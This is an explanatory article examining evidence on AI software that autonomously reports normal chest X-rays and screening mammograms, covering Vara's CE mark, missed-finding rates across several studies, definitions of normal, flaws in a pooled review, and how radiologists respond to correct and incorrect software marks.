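In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received a Class IIb CE mark for software that reports some screening mammograms (breast X-rays) without a radiologist reading them. Vara calls this "autonomous triage", but unlike the triage software described earlier, it removes cases from the reading queue.

The certificate covers organised screening, in which a public programme invites women without symptoms for regular mammograms. Vara's software may report alone on the mammograms it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. It may not report alone on women who have symptoms or who need a mammogram to investigate a problem. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Europe, and Vara says about 97% turn out to be normal.

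Vara attributes the certification largely to its monitoring system, ATMON. It sets the threshold at each screening site and checks for changes in the mammography machines, software faults and shifts in daily performance. It also tracks how many cancers the site finds and how many women it recalls for further tests. If a measure moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the whole site to full reading by radiologists, whereas an audit might only produce a report. Vara's announcement doesn't give the limits.

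ATMON is more likely to detect a sudden change in scores from a new machine than a small, steady rate of missed cancers, because some measures react faster than others. For example, a site that screens 12,000 women a year and finds six cancers per 1,000 would find 72 cancers. If the software wrongly cleared one cancer in 20, that count would fall by three or four, while chance alone could move it by about 16 in either direction.

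The certification also shows how a CE mark can go beyond the published evidence. Vara points to the German study PRAIM, in which radiologists chose whether to use its software. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. But PRAIM tested software that supported two radiologists, which isn't the arrangement on the certificate. The notified body may have seen other evidence, including Vara's seven years of monitoring data, but Vara hasn't named the body.

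Screening programmes still have to decide whether to use the autonomous mode. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that the mode is available subject to national guidelines, and Vara acknowledges that some guidelines don't yet permit it. In the UK, IR(ME)R covers mammograms as well as chest X-rays, so the mode faces the same obstacle as ChestLink.

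If a screening programme adopts Vara's software, what it learns will apply only partly to hospital chest X-rays. Organised screening, like the diabetic eye checks described earlier, covers people without known symptoms, looks for one disease and invites people back. None of this is true of the smoker's chest X-ray. Mammograms also follow a standard pattern.

Accuracy figures don't transfer either, because so few of the women have cancer. If six in 1,000 women have cancer, clearing mammograms at random would give a negative predictive value of 99.4%, the same as in the earlier GP example.

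Screening programmes also record biopsy results and can count the cancers that doctors find between screening rounds. Hospitals could copy the simpler parts of ATMON by tracking the share of chest X-rays that the software clears on each machine and returning to human reading if that share jumps. They could also check whether patients newly diagnosed with lung cancer had a cleared X-ray in the previous two years, but this would not reveal missed infections, collapsed lungs or misplaced tubes.

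## How often software wrongly clears an abnormal X-ray

UK hospitals may try out software that clears chest X-rays as long as a person still reports every image. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a silent trial of this kind on 63,083 X-rays of adults at five NHS hospital sites over 12 months.

The software, Annalise CXR Enterprise, classed 12,422 of the X-rays (20%) as normal. The researchers used another program to sort the radiologists' written reports into normal and abnormal, and it labelled the reports for about 750 of these X-rays as abnormal. The researchers set aside 412 cases that it had mislabelled. Experts reviewed the rest and concluded that Annalise had missed something clinically significant on 31 X-rays. Most of these findings were faint or overlapped other structures, as the 64-year-old smoker's cancer overlaps his rib.

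Storey and colleagues put the rate of significant misses at 0.05%, which is 31 divided by all 63,083 X-rays. But the software left 50,661 of those for a radiologist, so it couldn't have wrongly cleared them. It missed something significant on 31 of the 12,422 X-rays it did clear, or 0.25%, and this rate of about one in 400 is the one a GP with a normal report needs. If the trial's rates held for the nearly 7 million chest X-rays that English hospitals take each year, the software would clear about 1.4 million and miss something significant on about 3,400.

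The experts looked only at cases where the software and the original report disagreed. A cancer that both missed therefore counts in the trial as a correct result, so the 0.25% is a minimum.

This gap matters less for the choice between the two arrangements, because a cancer that both the software and the radiologist would miss goes unreported either way. Radiologists had caught all 31 significant findings, so 31 is a fair estimate of the extra misses at the five sites in a year if the software had reported alone. Storey and colleagues suggest a more cautious approach, moving the cleared X-rays down the queue so that a radiologist would still find the 31, but later.

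An earlier British study, which AuntMinnie previewed in 2024, found a similar result for a different product, ChestLink. The software cleared 9,821 of 82,761 X-rays. Clinicians had reported abnormalities on 426 of the cleared X-rays, and the researchers judged 15 of these to be clinically significant, or 0.15% of all those cleared. They too relied on the original reports, so this rate is also a minimum.

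### Working out the share of wrong normal reports

Companies and researchers usually report sensitivity and specificity. A hospital has to combine these figures with its own rate of abnormal X-rays to estimate how many normal reports will be wrong. The Danish study that did the most to start the current debate shows how this calculation works.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, 2023) tested software on chest X-rays taken at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region in January 2020. The 1,529 patients had a median age of 69 and came from emergency departments, wards and outpatient clinics. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* identifies the software as ChestLink 2.6. Three chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal and 429 normal. The software wrongly cleared 10 of the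 abnormal X-rays and kept the other 1,090 for a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It cleared 120 of the normal ones, a specificity of 28.0%, and could therefore have correctly reported 7.8% of all the X-rays by itself.

Let p be the share of X-rays that are abnormal, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Wrongly cleared X-rays make up p(1 − Se) of the total and correctly cleared ones (1 − p)Sp, so the share of cleared X-rays that are abnormal, which is one minus the negative predictive value, is

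p(1 − Se) ÷ [p(1 − Se) + (1 − p)Sp].

In the Danish hospitals, p was 72%. The formula then gives 7.7%, which matches the count of ten abnormal X-rays among the 130 that the software cleared. The table shows the formula's results for other groups of patients, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

| Share of X-rays that are abnormal | Share of all X-rays cleared | Share of cleared X-rays that are abnormal |
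|---|---|---|
| 72% | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 14.4% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 22.6% | 0.81% |
| 10% | 25.3% | 0.36% |

On these figures, the same software would be wrong about 1 in every 13 X-rays it reports as normal on a Copenhagen ward, and 1 in every 280 among mostly healthy people.

These percentages count any abnormality, including healed fractures and scars. Chest radiologists classed 617 of the Danish X-rays as critical, and the software cleared only one of them. According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* (2023), that X-ray was of a 44-year-old man with chest pain, breathlessness and faint signs of pneumonia. The radiologist who reported the X-ray had also called it normal, but a CT scan five hours later showed the infection.

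Software can miss many abnormal X-rays even when few of its normal reports are wrong. The Indian software mentioned earlier missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but according to Vasilev and colleagues, only 1,011 of the roughly 1.01 million X-rays it cleared were abnormal. That share, 0.1%, is far better than ChestLink's in Denmark, but it was this low because only 3,033 X-rays in the whole study were abnormal. A systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, gives a smaller example of software that found three of four pneumothorax cases and had a negative predictive value of 99.7%. A hospital needs to know both the share of normal reports that are wrong, which is the risk to a patient with a normal report, and the share of abnormal X-rays that are missed, which is the risk to a patient with a disease.

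### What counts as normal

The Danish study of 1,529 patients defined normal strictly, allowing no chronic changes or anatomical variants. Under a looser definition, some of the software's errors would count as correct answers.

Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) show how large this effect is in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*. Three chest radiologists graded each of 1,670 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals as normal, clinically irrelevant (such as a pacemaker), clinically relevant (such as an enlarged heart or an old rib fracture), urgent or critical. Lunit's software scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100. Lunit had not designed it to clear normal X-rays, so the researchers treated an X-ray as normal if the highest of its ten scores was low enough. They tried a strict threshold and Lunit's default one.

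| | Strict threshold | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays cleared | 314 | 753 |
| Cleared with any abnormality | 60 (19%) | 311 (41%) |
| Cleared with a clinically relevant, urgent or critical finding | 15 (4.8%) | 109 (14%) |
| Cleared with an urgent or critical finding | 4 (1.3%) | 28 (3.7%) |

At the strict threshold, the software was wrong about one in five, one in 21 or one in 79 of the X-rays it cleared, depending on which missed findings count as errors. Missing the 75-year-old woman's healed rib fracture counts as an error in the first two figures but not in the third.

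The three radiologists disagreed about which misses were urgent. All three agreed on only one of the four graded urgent, a mass where the airways and blood vessels enter the left lung, which a CT scan confirmed. Two thought a small nodule was urgent, but other CT scans showed it was a harmless lymph node. Schalekamp and colleagues think the software may have missed the mass because that part of the chest was not on its list of things to check. A hospital should ask for that list before it lets software clear X-rays, since a normal report implies that someone has checked everything.

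Staff at Behold.ai, a London company, reported results for its software in a preprint, *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023). The software analysed 4,654 X-rays that GPs had requested at NHS trusts in Somerset and in Calderdale and Huddersfield. The definition of normal allowed almost nothing except mild curvature of the spine in people over 35. The software issued normal reports, but one of three radiologists then checked every X-ray it had cleared, on average within four hours, which may be how the arrangement satisfied IR(ME)R.

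With thresholds adjusted afterwards, the software cleared 930 X-rays, or 20% of the total. The radiologists found 36 of these (3.9%) abnormal but judged none of the abnormalities clinically significant. Ten of the 36 showed old or harmless changes to the bones. Doctors at the two trusts said they would not have reported many of the others either, and under a definition of "abnormal" closer to theirs, the number fell to 22.

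I would not dismiss all of the 36 as trivial, though.

  

Nine of the images were poor quality, and three of those cut off the top of a lung, where a tumour could be missed. The list of potentially serious findings left out consolidation, the dense shadowing that pneumonia causes.

AuntMinnie's *Can ‘normal filtering’ AI save radiologists time?* quotes Lee, a medical director at Lunit, as saying it is "actually impossible to define a single definition of what is normal". Lunit trained a newer model to treat medical devices, bad positioning and poor image quality as abnormal, so those X-rays go to a person. Nash and colleagues want the profession or a regulator to set a definition of normal before any hospital uses autonomous reporting. They also want manufacturers to publish the definition they used in development. Publishing would be easier, and even without a shared definition it would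 let a hospital see why two products report different error rates.

### Who decides what the X-ray showed

Researchers also need a reference standard, the answer against which they mark the software. The cheapest is the report already in the patient's record.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Chest X-Rays with No Significant Findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) tested ChestLink on 9,579 X-rays from primary care in Oulu, Finland. One of the researchers works for Oxipit, which makes the software. ChestLink cleared 156 X-rays that radiologists had reported as abnormal. Two radiologists reviewed those together and decided that 147 showed nothing more significant than, for example, a healed rib fracture or slight thickening of the lung's lining. That left nine misses among about 1,700 cleared X-rays, or 0.5%. Without the second review, the figure would have been 9%.

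The re-reading was reasonable, since GPs want to know about treatable disease, but it favoured the software in three ways. The two radiologists reviewed only X-rays that the software had cleared and a colleague had called abnormal, so each time they overruled the colleague, a miss became a correct answer. They didn't re-examine the abnormal X-rays that the software had not cleared, many of which probably showed equally minor findings, and this inflates the sensitivity of 99.8%. They also counted findings visible only from the side as insignificant, because the software could analyse only front views. All nine remaining misses were mild, such as a slightly enlarged heart or a little fluid.

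The studies differ in method as well as in patients, so their results are hard to rank:

| Where | How researchers found the errors | Cleared | Serious misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five NHS sites | Experts reviewed disagreements with reports | 12,422 | 31 (0.25%) |
| British inpatients and outpatients | Comparison with reports | 9,821 | 15 (0.15%) |
| Oulu primary care | Two radiologists reviewed disagreements with reports | 1,701 | 9 (0.5%) |
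| Somerset, Calderdale and Huddersfield GPs | One radiologist checked each cleared X-ray | 930 | 0 |
| Two Dutch hospitals | Three radiologists read every X-ray | 314 | 4 (1.3%) |
| Four Danish hospitals | Up to three radiologists read every X-ray | 130 | 1 (0.8%) |

The two studies in which specialists read every X-ray have the highest rates, as one would expect if comparison with old reports hides some misses. But those studies also had the sickest patients, and their rates are based on five misses in total. The behold.ai study found no serious misses in 930 cleared X-rays, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 310. This range includes the rate of one in 400 found in the five-site NHS trial.

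CT scans would be a more objective standard, but they show findings that no X-ray could. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* used CT as the standard for 940 patients and left out such findings, such as nodules smaller than 6 mm. But the patients were unusual because each had a medical reason for a CT scan, and 441 had at least one of the abnormalities under study.

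### Which patients

The table of Danish results assumed that software keeps the same sensitivity when it moves to healthier patients. There is evidence that it doesn't.

Dyer, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of an Artificial Intelligence Solution for Diagnosis of Normal Chest X-Rays*, who all worked for behold.ai, tested its software on 4,060 X-rays from nine NHS hospital sites. The software cleared 751 and missed an abnormality on 28 of them. The paper reports no significant difference between age groups in the share of cleared X-rays that were truly normal. Its counts allow a different comparison, which is the share of abnormal X-rays that the software missed at each age:

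| Age | X-rays | Share cleared | Abnormal X-rays | Abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 1,110 | 43% | 339 | 18 (5.3%) |
| 50 to 70 | 1,434 | 17% | 732 | 10 (1.4%) |
| Over 70 | 1,503 | 2% | 1,179 | 0 |

People under 50 had 15% of the abnormal X-rays but 18 of the 28 misses. One likely reason is that older people's X-rays usually show some wear or scarring, which raises the score above the threshold, so a radiologist checks the image and can spot anything else on it. A faint abnormality in a 35-year-old may be the only unusual thing on the X-ray. Assuming the same sensitivity and specificity at every age, the formula predicts that 1.3% of the cleared X-rays in the under-50s would be abnormal, but the actual share was 3.8%.

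So the estimate of 0.36% for a population with 10% abnormal X-rays is probably too low. A Korean study of people attending health checks, one of the 11 that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed, supports this. About 11% of the X-rays were abnormal, and the software cleared 2,526 X-rays, of which 18 (0.7%) were abnormal. That share is still small, but a company that tests its software on hospital patients and then sells it for health checks can't assume that the sensitivity will be the same.

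The age pattern also limits what autonomous reporting can offer patients like the 64-year-old smoker. The behold.ai software cleared 11% of the X-rays of people in their sixties, 3.4% of those in their seventies and 0.2% of those in their eighties. Most of the saving and most of the risk would therefore come from X-rays of younger adults, who are less likely to have cancer but have more years to lose if software misses it.

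The share of X-rays that the software cleared also varied across the nine hospital sites, from 3.5% to 30.6%, mainly because the share of normal X-rays ranged from 15% to 75%. At the smallest site, it cleared only 3.9%, although 42% were normal. The researchers found no significant difference in errors between men and women, but with ten misses in men and 18 in women, the study was too small to detect a modest difference.

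In *Doctor's Orders*, a German hospital study, Schweikhard, Kosanke and colleagues (2024) compared a Chinese company's software with two radiologists on 477 patients and found that agreement varied with age, sex and other illnesses. They warn of possible bias against elderly people and women. The software was an early version without a CE mark, so the finding is weak evidence about any product now on sale, but it is a reason to test each product on each group.

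### Trouble with the pooled figures

The January 2026 evidence review by Vasilev and colleagues combines 11 studies and gives a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8%. If both figures were right, software could clear about 95% of normal X-rays while missing about one in 45 abnormal ones. Hospitals can't safely plan on this, because several of the entries used to calculate the specificity look wrong.

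The review lists a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 60% for the two Dutch hospitals, based on 225 abnormal X-rays. Schalekamp and colleagues' study included 1,191 abnormal X-rays, and the software had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 53% at the strict threshold, or 74% and 92% at the default one. The review's 92% sensitivity seems to be the software's specificity at the default threshold, which is the share of normal X-rays it correctly identified.

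The review lists a specificity of 98.3% for a 2021 study by Dyer's group. But according to Keski-Filppula and colleagues, the software cleared only 24.9% of the normal X-rays, so its specificity was about 25%. Among 584 X-rays it cleared, the software missed a lung nodule, two masses and an area of consolidation.

The largest effect may come from the reviewers' own Moscow study, which is listed with 315,201 normal X-rays and no false alarms. It also lists 45% of X-rays as abnormal, although they came from preventive checks, where 1% to 20% is usual according to the review. Perhaps the study counted as abnormal every X-ray that the software did not clear, which would make the specificity 100% however well the software performed.

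The pooled sensitivity is less distorted, but it also includes the mistaken 92%. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low. They judged five of the 11 studies to be at high risk of bias, and only two of the 11 were prospective. The specificities from the Danish, British and Dutch studies are better for planning. They range from about 25% to 53% at thresholds strict enough for clearing X-rays.

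### How often radiologists miss things

Plesner and colleagues found that the hospitals' own reports mentioned an abnormality on 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 99.1% for ChestLink. This result has become a common argument for autonomous reporting, because software that misses one abnormality in 100 would still be an improvement if radiologists missed more.

Most of that difference probably comes from findings that radiologists left out on purpose, not from their errors. A radiologist asked whether a patient has pneumonia, for example, may see a healed fracture but leave it out because it would distract from the answer. If the panel marked that X-ray as abnormal, the report counted as a miss. Critical findings allow a fairer comparison because radiologists have little reason to omit them. For these, the software had a sensitivity of 99.8% and the reports 93.5%.

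But ChestLink reached that sensitivity by leaving 309 of the 429 normal X-rays uncleared. A radiologist can't leave every slightly doubtful X-ray undecided. The behold.ai researchers make a similar comparison, reporting that 96% of their software's normal results were right, against 89.1% of their radiologists'. The software gave a normal result only on the 18.5% of X-rays where its confidence was highest, while each radiologist had to decide on all of them.

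Plesner's group dealt with this problem in their 2024 study of 1,961 patients, mentioned earlier. They used a looser definition that counted an X-ray with only minor findings as "unremarkable". According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, the tool was an earlier version of the Annalise software in the NHS trial and can detect up to 124 findings.

The researchers set the software's threshold so that it missed as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' reports did, which was 158 of 1,231. A chest radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the software or a report. *AI Off-Label Tool Can Correctly Exclude Pathology in Chest Radiographs* (Gotkine, 2024) gives the rates of critical misses as 2.2% for the software and 1.1% for the reports. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner says the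 difference is probably because radiologists take the patient's situation into account, and concludes that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist before it reports alone.

The group then tried stricter thresholds. At a sensitivity of 99.9%, the software cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable X-rays, and at 98% it cleared 52.7%. At both settings it made fewer critical misses than the reports did. Moving from the stricter setting to the looser one would clear roughly 206 more unremarkable X-rays and 23 more abnormal ones, so about one in ten of the extra normal reports would be wrong. One of the X-rays the software missed at 98% but not at 99% came from a 67-year-old woman whose tumour looked like a harmless patch on the lung's lining. The reporting radiologist had sent her for a CT scan.

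Other researchers have looked for findings that radiologists missed in routine work by running software over X-rays that already had a report. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* covers 25,104 X-rays from two institutions. The software's results differed from 5,289 of the reports. After two rounds of human review, radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant misses (0.14% of the X-rays), 25 of them lung nodules. Alanampa, Keski-Filppula and Tervonen (2026) found that radiologists had missed nine clinically significant findings in nearly 10,000 X-rays in Oulu.

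Comparing these rates with the 0.25% from the NHS trial doesn't show that radiologists are safer. The radiologists' rates cover all X-rays, easy and difficult, and include only the misses that software could detect. The software's rate covers only the fifth of X-rays that were easiest for it, and includes only the misses that radiologists had caught. Neither rate includes abnormalities that both radiologists and software would miss.

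A direct comparison would have the software and a radiologist read the same X-rays that the software cleared, which favors the radiologist by definition. The software called all of these X-rays normal, so it missed every abnormality among them, and a radiologist can only miss as many or fewer. Removing the radiologist therefore can't reduce the number of abnormalities missed in the cleared X-rays, however low the software's error rate.

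Any gain has to come from elsewhere. Radiologists might read the remaining X-rays sooner or more carefully, and some patients might avoid tests for findings that don't matter. The second benefit seems real, since in the Finnish re-reading the two radiologists judged 147 of their colleagues' 156 extra findings to be insignificant, over-diagnosed or otherwise unremarkable. A hospital has to weigh these benefits against the significant findings that nobody would report, such as the 31 at the five NHS sites.

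## How clinicians respond to findings marked by software

The radiologists who caught the software's 31 significant misses at the five NHS sites had not seen its output. Assistive software displays its marks or scores, and the case for showing them depends on the assumption that clinicians will accept the correct ones and reject the wrong ones.

An invented example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose 300 people have abnormal X-rays. Detection software marks 270 and misses 30, while a radiologist reading alone misses 15%, or 45. If the radiologist's misses are independent of the software's, and the radiologist accepts every correct mark, an abnormality goes unreported only when both miss it. That happens on 15% of the software's 30 misses, or 4.5 X-rays on average.

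If automation bias leads the radiologist to treat a missing mark as reassurance and pass half of the software's 30 misses as normal without searching, those 15 go unreported. The radiologist searches the other 15 and misses about two, so the total is about 17. Automation neglect, in which the radiologist dismisses correct marks, can cause about as many misses. Reading alone, the radiologist would have missed about 40 of the 270 marked X-rays. If the radiologist dismisses one in three of the marks that would have prevented those misses, about 13.5 go unreported. Adding the 4.5 that both the radiologist and the software miss brings the total to about 18.

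| What the radiologist does | Abnormal X-rays missed, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Reads without software | 45 |
| Copies the software's answer every time | 30 |
| Searches every X-ray but dismisses a third of the marks that would have helped | 18 |
| Accepts every correct mark but passes half of the software's misses unsearched | 17 |
| Searches every X-ray and accepts every correct mark | 4.5 |

Software can therefore help even a radiologist who relies on it too much. But it is optimistic to assume that the radiologist's errors are independent of the software's. Most of the findings that the software missed at the NHS sites were faint or overlapped other structures, which makes them hard for people to see too. If the radiologist missed 40% of the 30 findings that the software missed, instead of 15%, 12 would go unreported even after a full search of every X-ray.

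### When the marks are wrong

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tracked three radiologists' eye movements as they looked for lung nodules and masses on 180 chest X-rays. Each radiologist read every X-ray twice, first with boxes marked on it and at least two weeks later without them. The researchers chose where the boxes went but told the radiologists that the boxes came from AI with 80% sensitivity and specificity. Of the 120 X-rays with a nodule or mass, 96 had a correct box. Of the 60 without one, 12 had a false box.

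The table gives the share of X-rays each radiologist judged correctly, first without boxes and then with them.

| X-rays | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule with a correct box (96) | 70% → 83% | 82% → 99% | 64% → 85% |
| Nodule with no box on the image (12) | 58% → 67% | 67% → 17% | 42% → 58% |
| No nodule, false box (12) | 100% → 92% | 58% → 17% | 100% → 83% |
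| No nodule, no box (48) | 94% → 73% | 65% → 98% | 96% → 88% |

Radiologist 2 agreed with the AI display on 95% of X-rays. This reader found eight of the 12 completely unmarked nodules when working alone, but only two with the boxes. Such a reader gives the 64-year-old smoker little protection if software leaves his cancer unmarked. Yet Radiologist 2 judged 146 of 180 X-rays correctly with the boxes and 133 without them, because the boxes were right 80% of the time and the radiologist alone only 74%. A study that reported only overall accuracy would show an improvement and hide that the radiologist had almost stopped catching the software's errors.

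Radiologists 1 and 3 rejected 21 of their 24 false boxes and found slightly more of the unmarked nodules than they had alone. But they called 19 of the 96 normal, unmarked X-rays abnormal, compared with five when they read without boxes. They knew that the software missed one nodule in five, which may have made them suspicious of images with no box.

Eye-tracking evidence partly eases the concern that marks make radiologists search less. Matsumoto and colleagues found that when the software correctly boxed a nodule, radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. They did not run this analysis on X-rays where the software missed the nodule, where a shorter search would do the most harm. In a mammography study they cite, radiologists using AI looked at less of the breast but were more accurate.

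The radiologists also took 4.9 seconds longer per X-ray with the boxes, but they all saw the boxes in their first session, so unfamiliarity with the task may explain part of the delay. *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* describes a competition that used the opposite order, in which 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays alone and then 50 different ones with AI. Their average score rose from 597 to 619, and their time per X-ray fell from 66 seconds to 39. Practice or an easier second set could explain some of both changes.

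Larger groups of clinicians also accept wrong advice. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, 2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung. The researchers wrote the AI's advice and made it wrong for six X-rays. Participants who saw only the image and the advice followed the wrong advice 49% of the time, mostly without zooming in or making any other recorded check. Some would probably have given the same wrong answers without advice, but the study cannot show how many because no group read the X-rays unaided.

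The biggest effects come from studies of mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. These ratings were right for the first 10 mammograms, which built up the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

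| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the software was wrong, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, experience gave no protection when the software wrongly made a mammogram look less suspicious. That error most resembles a wrongly cleared X-ray. However, the rating scale has several steps, so a radiologist who moved one step towards the software's rating counts as wrong even if the patient would have had the same follow-up.

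In an earlier experiment, reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided each time whether the patient needed a CT scan. They had no AI results the first time. The other three times, they saw sham AI results that were wrong on 12 X-rays, with eight false alarms and four misses. The wrong results increased the radiologists' own false alarms, according to *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*.

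People may respond this way to advice in general, not just advice from machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who wrote all the advice themselves and labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried.

None of these experiments shows by itself that clinicians trust software too much. A sensible reader gives weight to a tool that is usually right, and so will sometimes accept its errors. In another reader study described in the same review on human–AI interaction, 30 radiologists and trainees read 120 chest X-rays, half of which showed malignant nodules. More accurate software improved their performance and also made them more willing to accept its suggestions, as it should have. To call this bias, a researcher needs to know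 how much the software should have changed the reader's judgment.

### How far a reader should move

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists read X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. They read some with only the image, and others with the patient's history, AI output or both. The AI was CheXpert, an academic program from 2019, which gave a probability for each finding but did not mark findings with boxes on the image. The radiologists gave their own probabilities for each X-ray, and the researchers compared these with the average probability from five experienced chest radiologists. They counted a finding as present if that average was above 50%.

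The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a shadow where the lung should contain air) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. On these, CheXpert agreed with the panel more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its output cut the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the software's by 18%. But on average it brought them no closer to the panel's answer, and they took 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history cut their average error by 4%.

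Bayes' rule gives the ideal response to a software score. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance that an X-ray shows an opacity. The odds, which are the probability that the opacity is present divided by the probability that it is absent, are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. The software then gives a score that is nine times as common for X-rays with an opacity as for those without, so the score's likelihood ratio is nine. If the score is new information, the radiologist should multiply the odds by nine, which gives 3.86, or a 79% chance.

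Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a researcher can measure how much weight a reader gives to each part:

log-odds of final opinion = b × log(likelihood ratio of the score) + d × log-odds of the reader's own opinion.

A reader who follows Bayes' rule has b = 1 and d = 1. Automation bias means that b is larger than d, so the reader gives the software too much weight compared with their own reading. Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d. Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. In log-odds, radiologists therefore moved about a quarter as far as the score seemed to justify. The radiologist in the example would go from 30% to only 46%:

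0.26 × 2.20 + 0.88 × (−0.85) = −0.18, which converts to a probability of 46%.

The harm from the software comes from a mistake that Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The software and the radiologist look at the same image, so the score partly reflects what the radiologist has already seen, but the radiologists in the experiment treated it as separate evidence. Giving the score too little weight would not be harmful by itself, because a radiologist who moved in the right direction but not far enough would still do better than one without the software.

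Suppose 20% of patients have an opacity. A radiologist thinks a particular patient has a 60% chance of one, and the software gives a score of 40%. The software usually gives a higher score to X-rays that worry a radiologist this much, so 40% is evidence against an opacity. If the correct likelihood ratio is 0.6, the radiologist should drop from 60% to 47%. A radiologist who instead compares 40% with the 20% average would treat the score as evidence for an opacity, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. With that ratio and the estimated weights, the radiologist would rise to 65%.

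Agarwal and colleagues could sort the readings by how this mistake should affect them:

| Direction of the radiologist's expected response | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The average didn't change because the gain in the first quarter of readings almost exactly cancelled the losses in the rest. Radiologists did better when the software's score strongly indicated that a finding was absent, and worse when the score was in the middle of the range. They also did better when they had been unsure, and worse when they had been confident that nothing was there.

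These results conflict less with the mammogram experiment than they seem to. Dratsch and colleagues measured whether wrong advice changed readers' answers, while Agarwal and colleagues measured whether the change was bigger or smaller than the software's accuracy warranted. Radiologists can underuse a good tool overall and still accept some of its errors. The software's output also differed, because Agarwal and colleagues gave readers a probability for each finding, which they could weigh against their own judgment, and Dratsch and colleagues gave them a single suggested rating, which is easy to adopt unchanged. The estimate of 0.26 is therefore a poor guide to how radiologists would use boxes drawn on the image, which several commercial products supply.

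### Which readers gain

Individual results also varied around the average. In the same experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved with AI and the rest did not. Hospitals might hope to identify in advance those who would improve and offer the software only to them.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested what predicted which radiologists would gain from AI assistance, using data from 140 radiologists across 15 findings. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI before did not predict who would gain. Contrary to a common assumption, radiologists who were less accurate alone didn't reliably gain more either.

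Regression to the mean may explain why earlier research found that weaker radiologists gain the most from software. A radiologist who happens to do badly on one set of X-rays will probably do better on the next reading, with or without software, so measuring skill and improvement on the same X-rays exaggerates how much weak readers gain. Yu and colleagues reproduced this false result, and it disappeared when they measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another.

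The software's own errors mattered much more. Yu and colleagues scored both the software and the radiologists by how far their probabilities were from the panel's, on a scale of 0 to 100. When the software was less than 20 points from the panel, seeing its output brought radiologists 0.7 points closer to the panel. When it was more than 80 points away, seeing its output moved them 16.8 points further from the panel. There were about 176,000 readings in the first group and 371 in the second, so the large errors had little effect on the average, though they could be serious for the patients concerned.

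Yu and colleagues found that radiologists generally did better with software that underestimated a finding's probability than with software that overestimated it by the same amount. This is mildly reassuring about missed findings, but they measured the distance between probabilities, not the number of diseases that went unreported.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists and partly answered who gains from AI. Martin counted yes-or-no judgements on the 15 findings. Accuracy was high even without AI, at 90.1%, because most of the findings are absent from most X-rays. With AI it was 90.6%, or about five fewer errors per 1,000 judgements. Martin also measured calibration, which is how well a radiologist's confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated radiologist who is 90% sure on average is right about 90% of the time.

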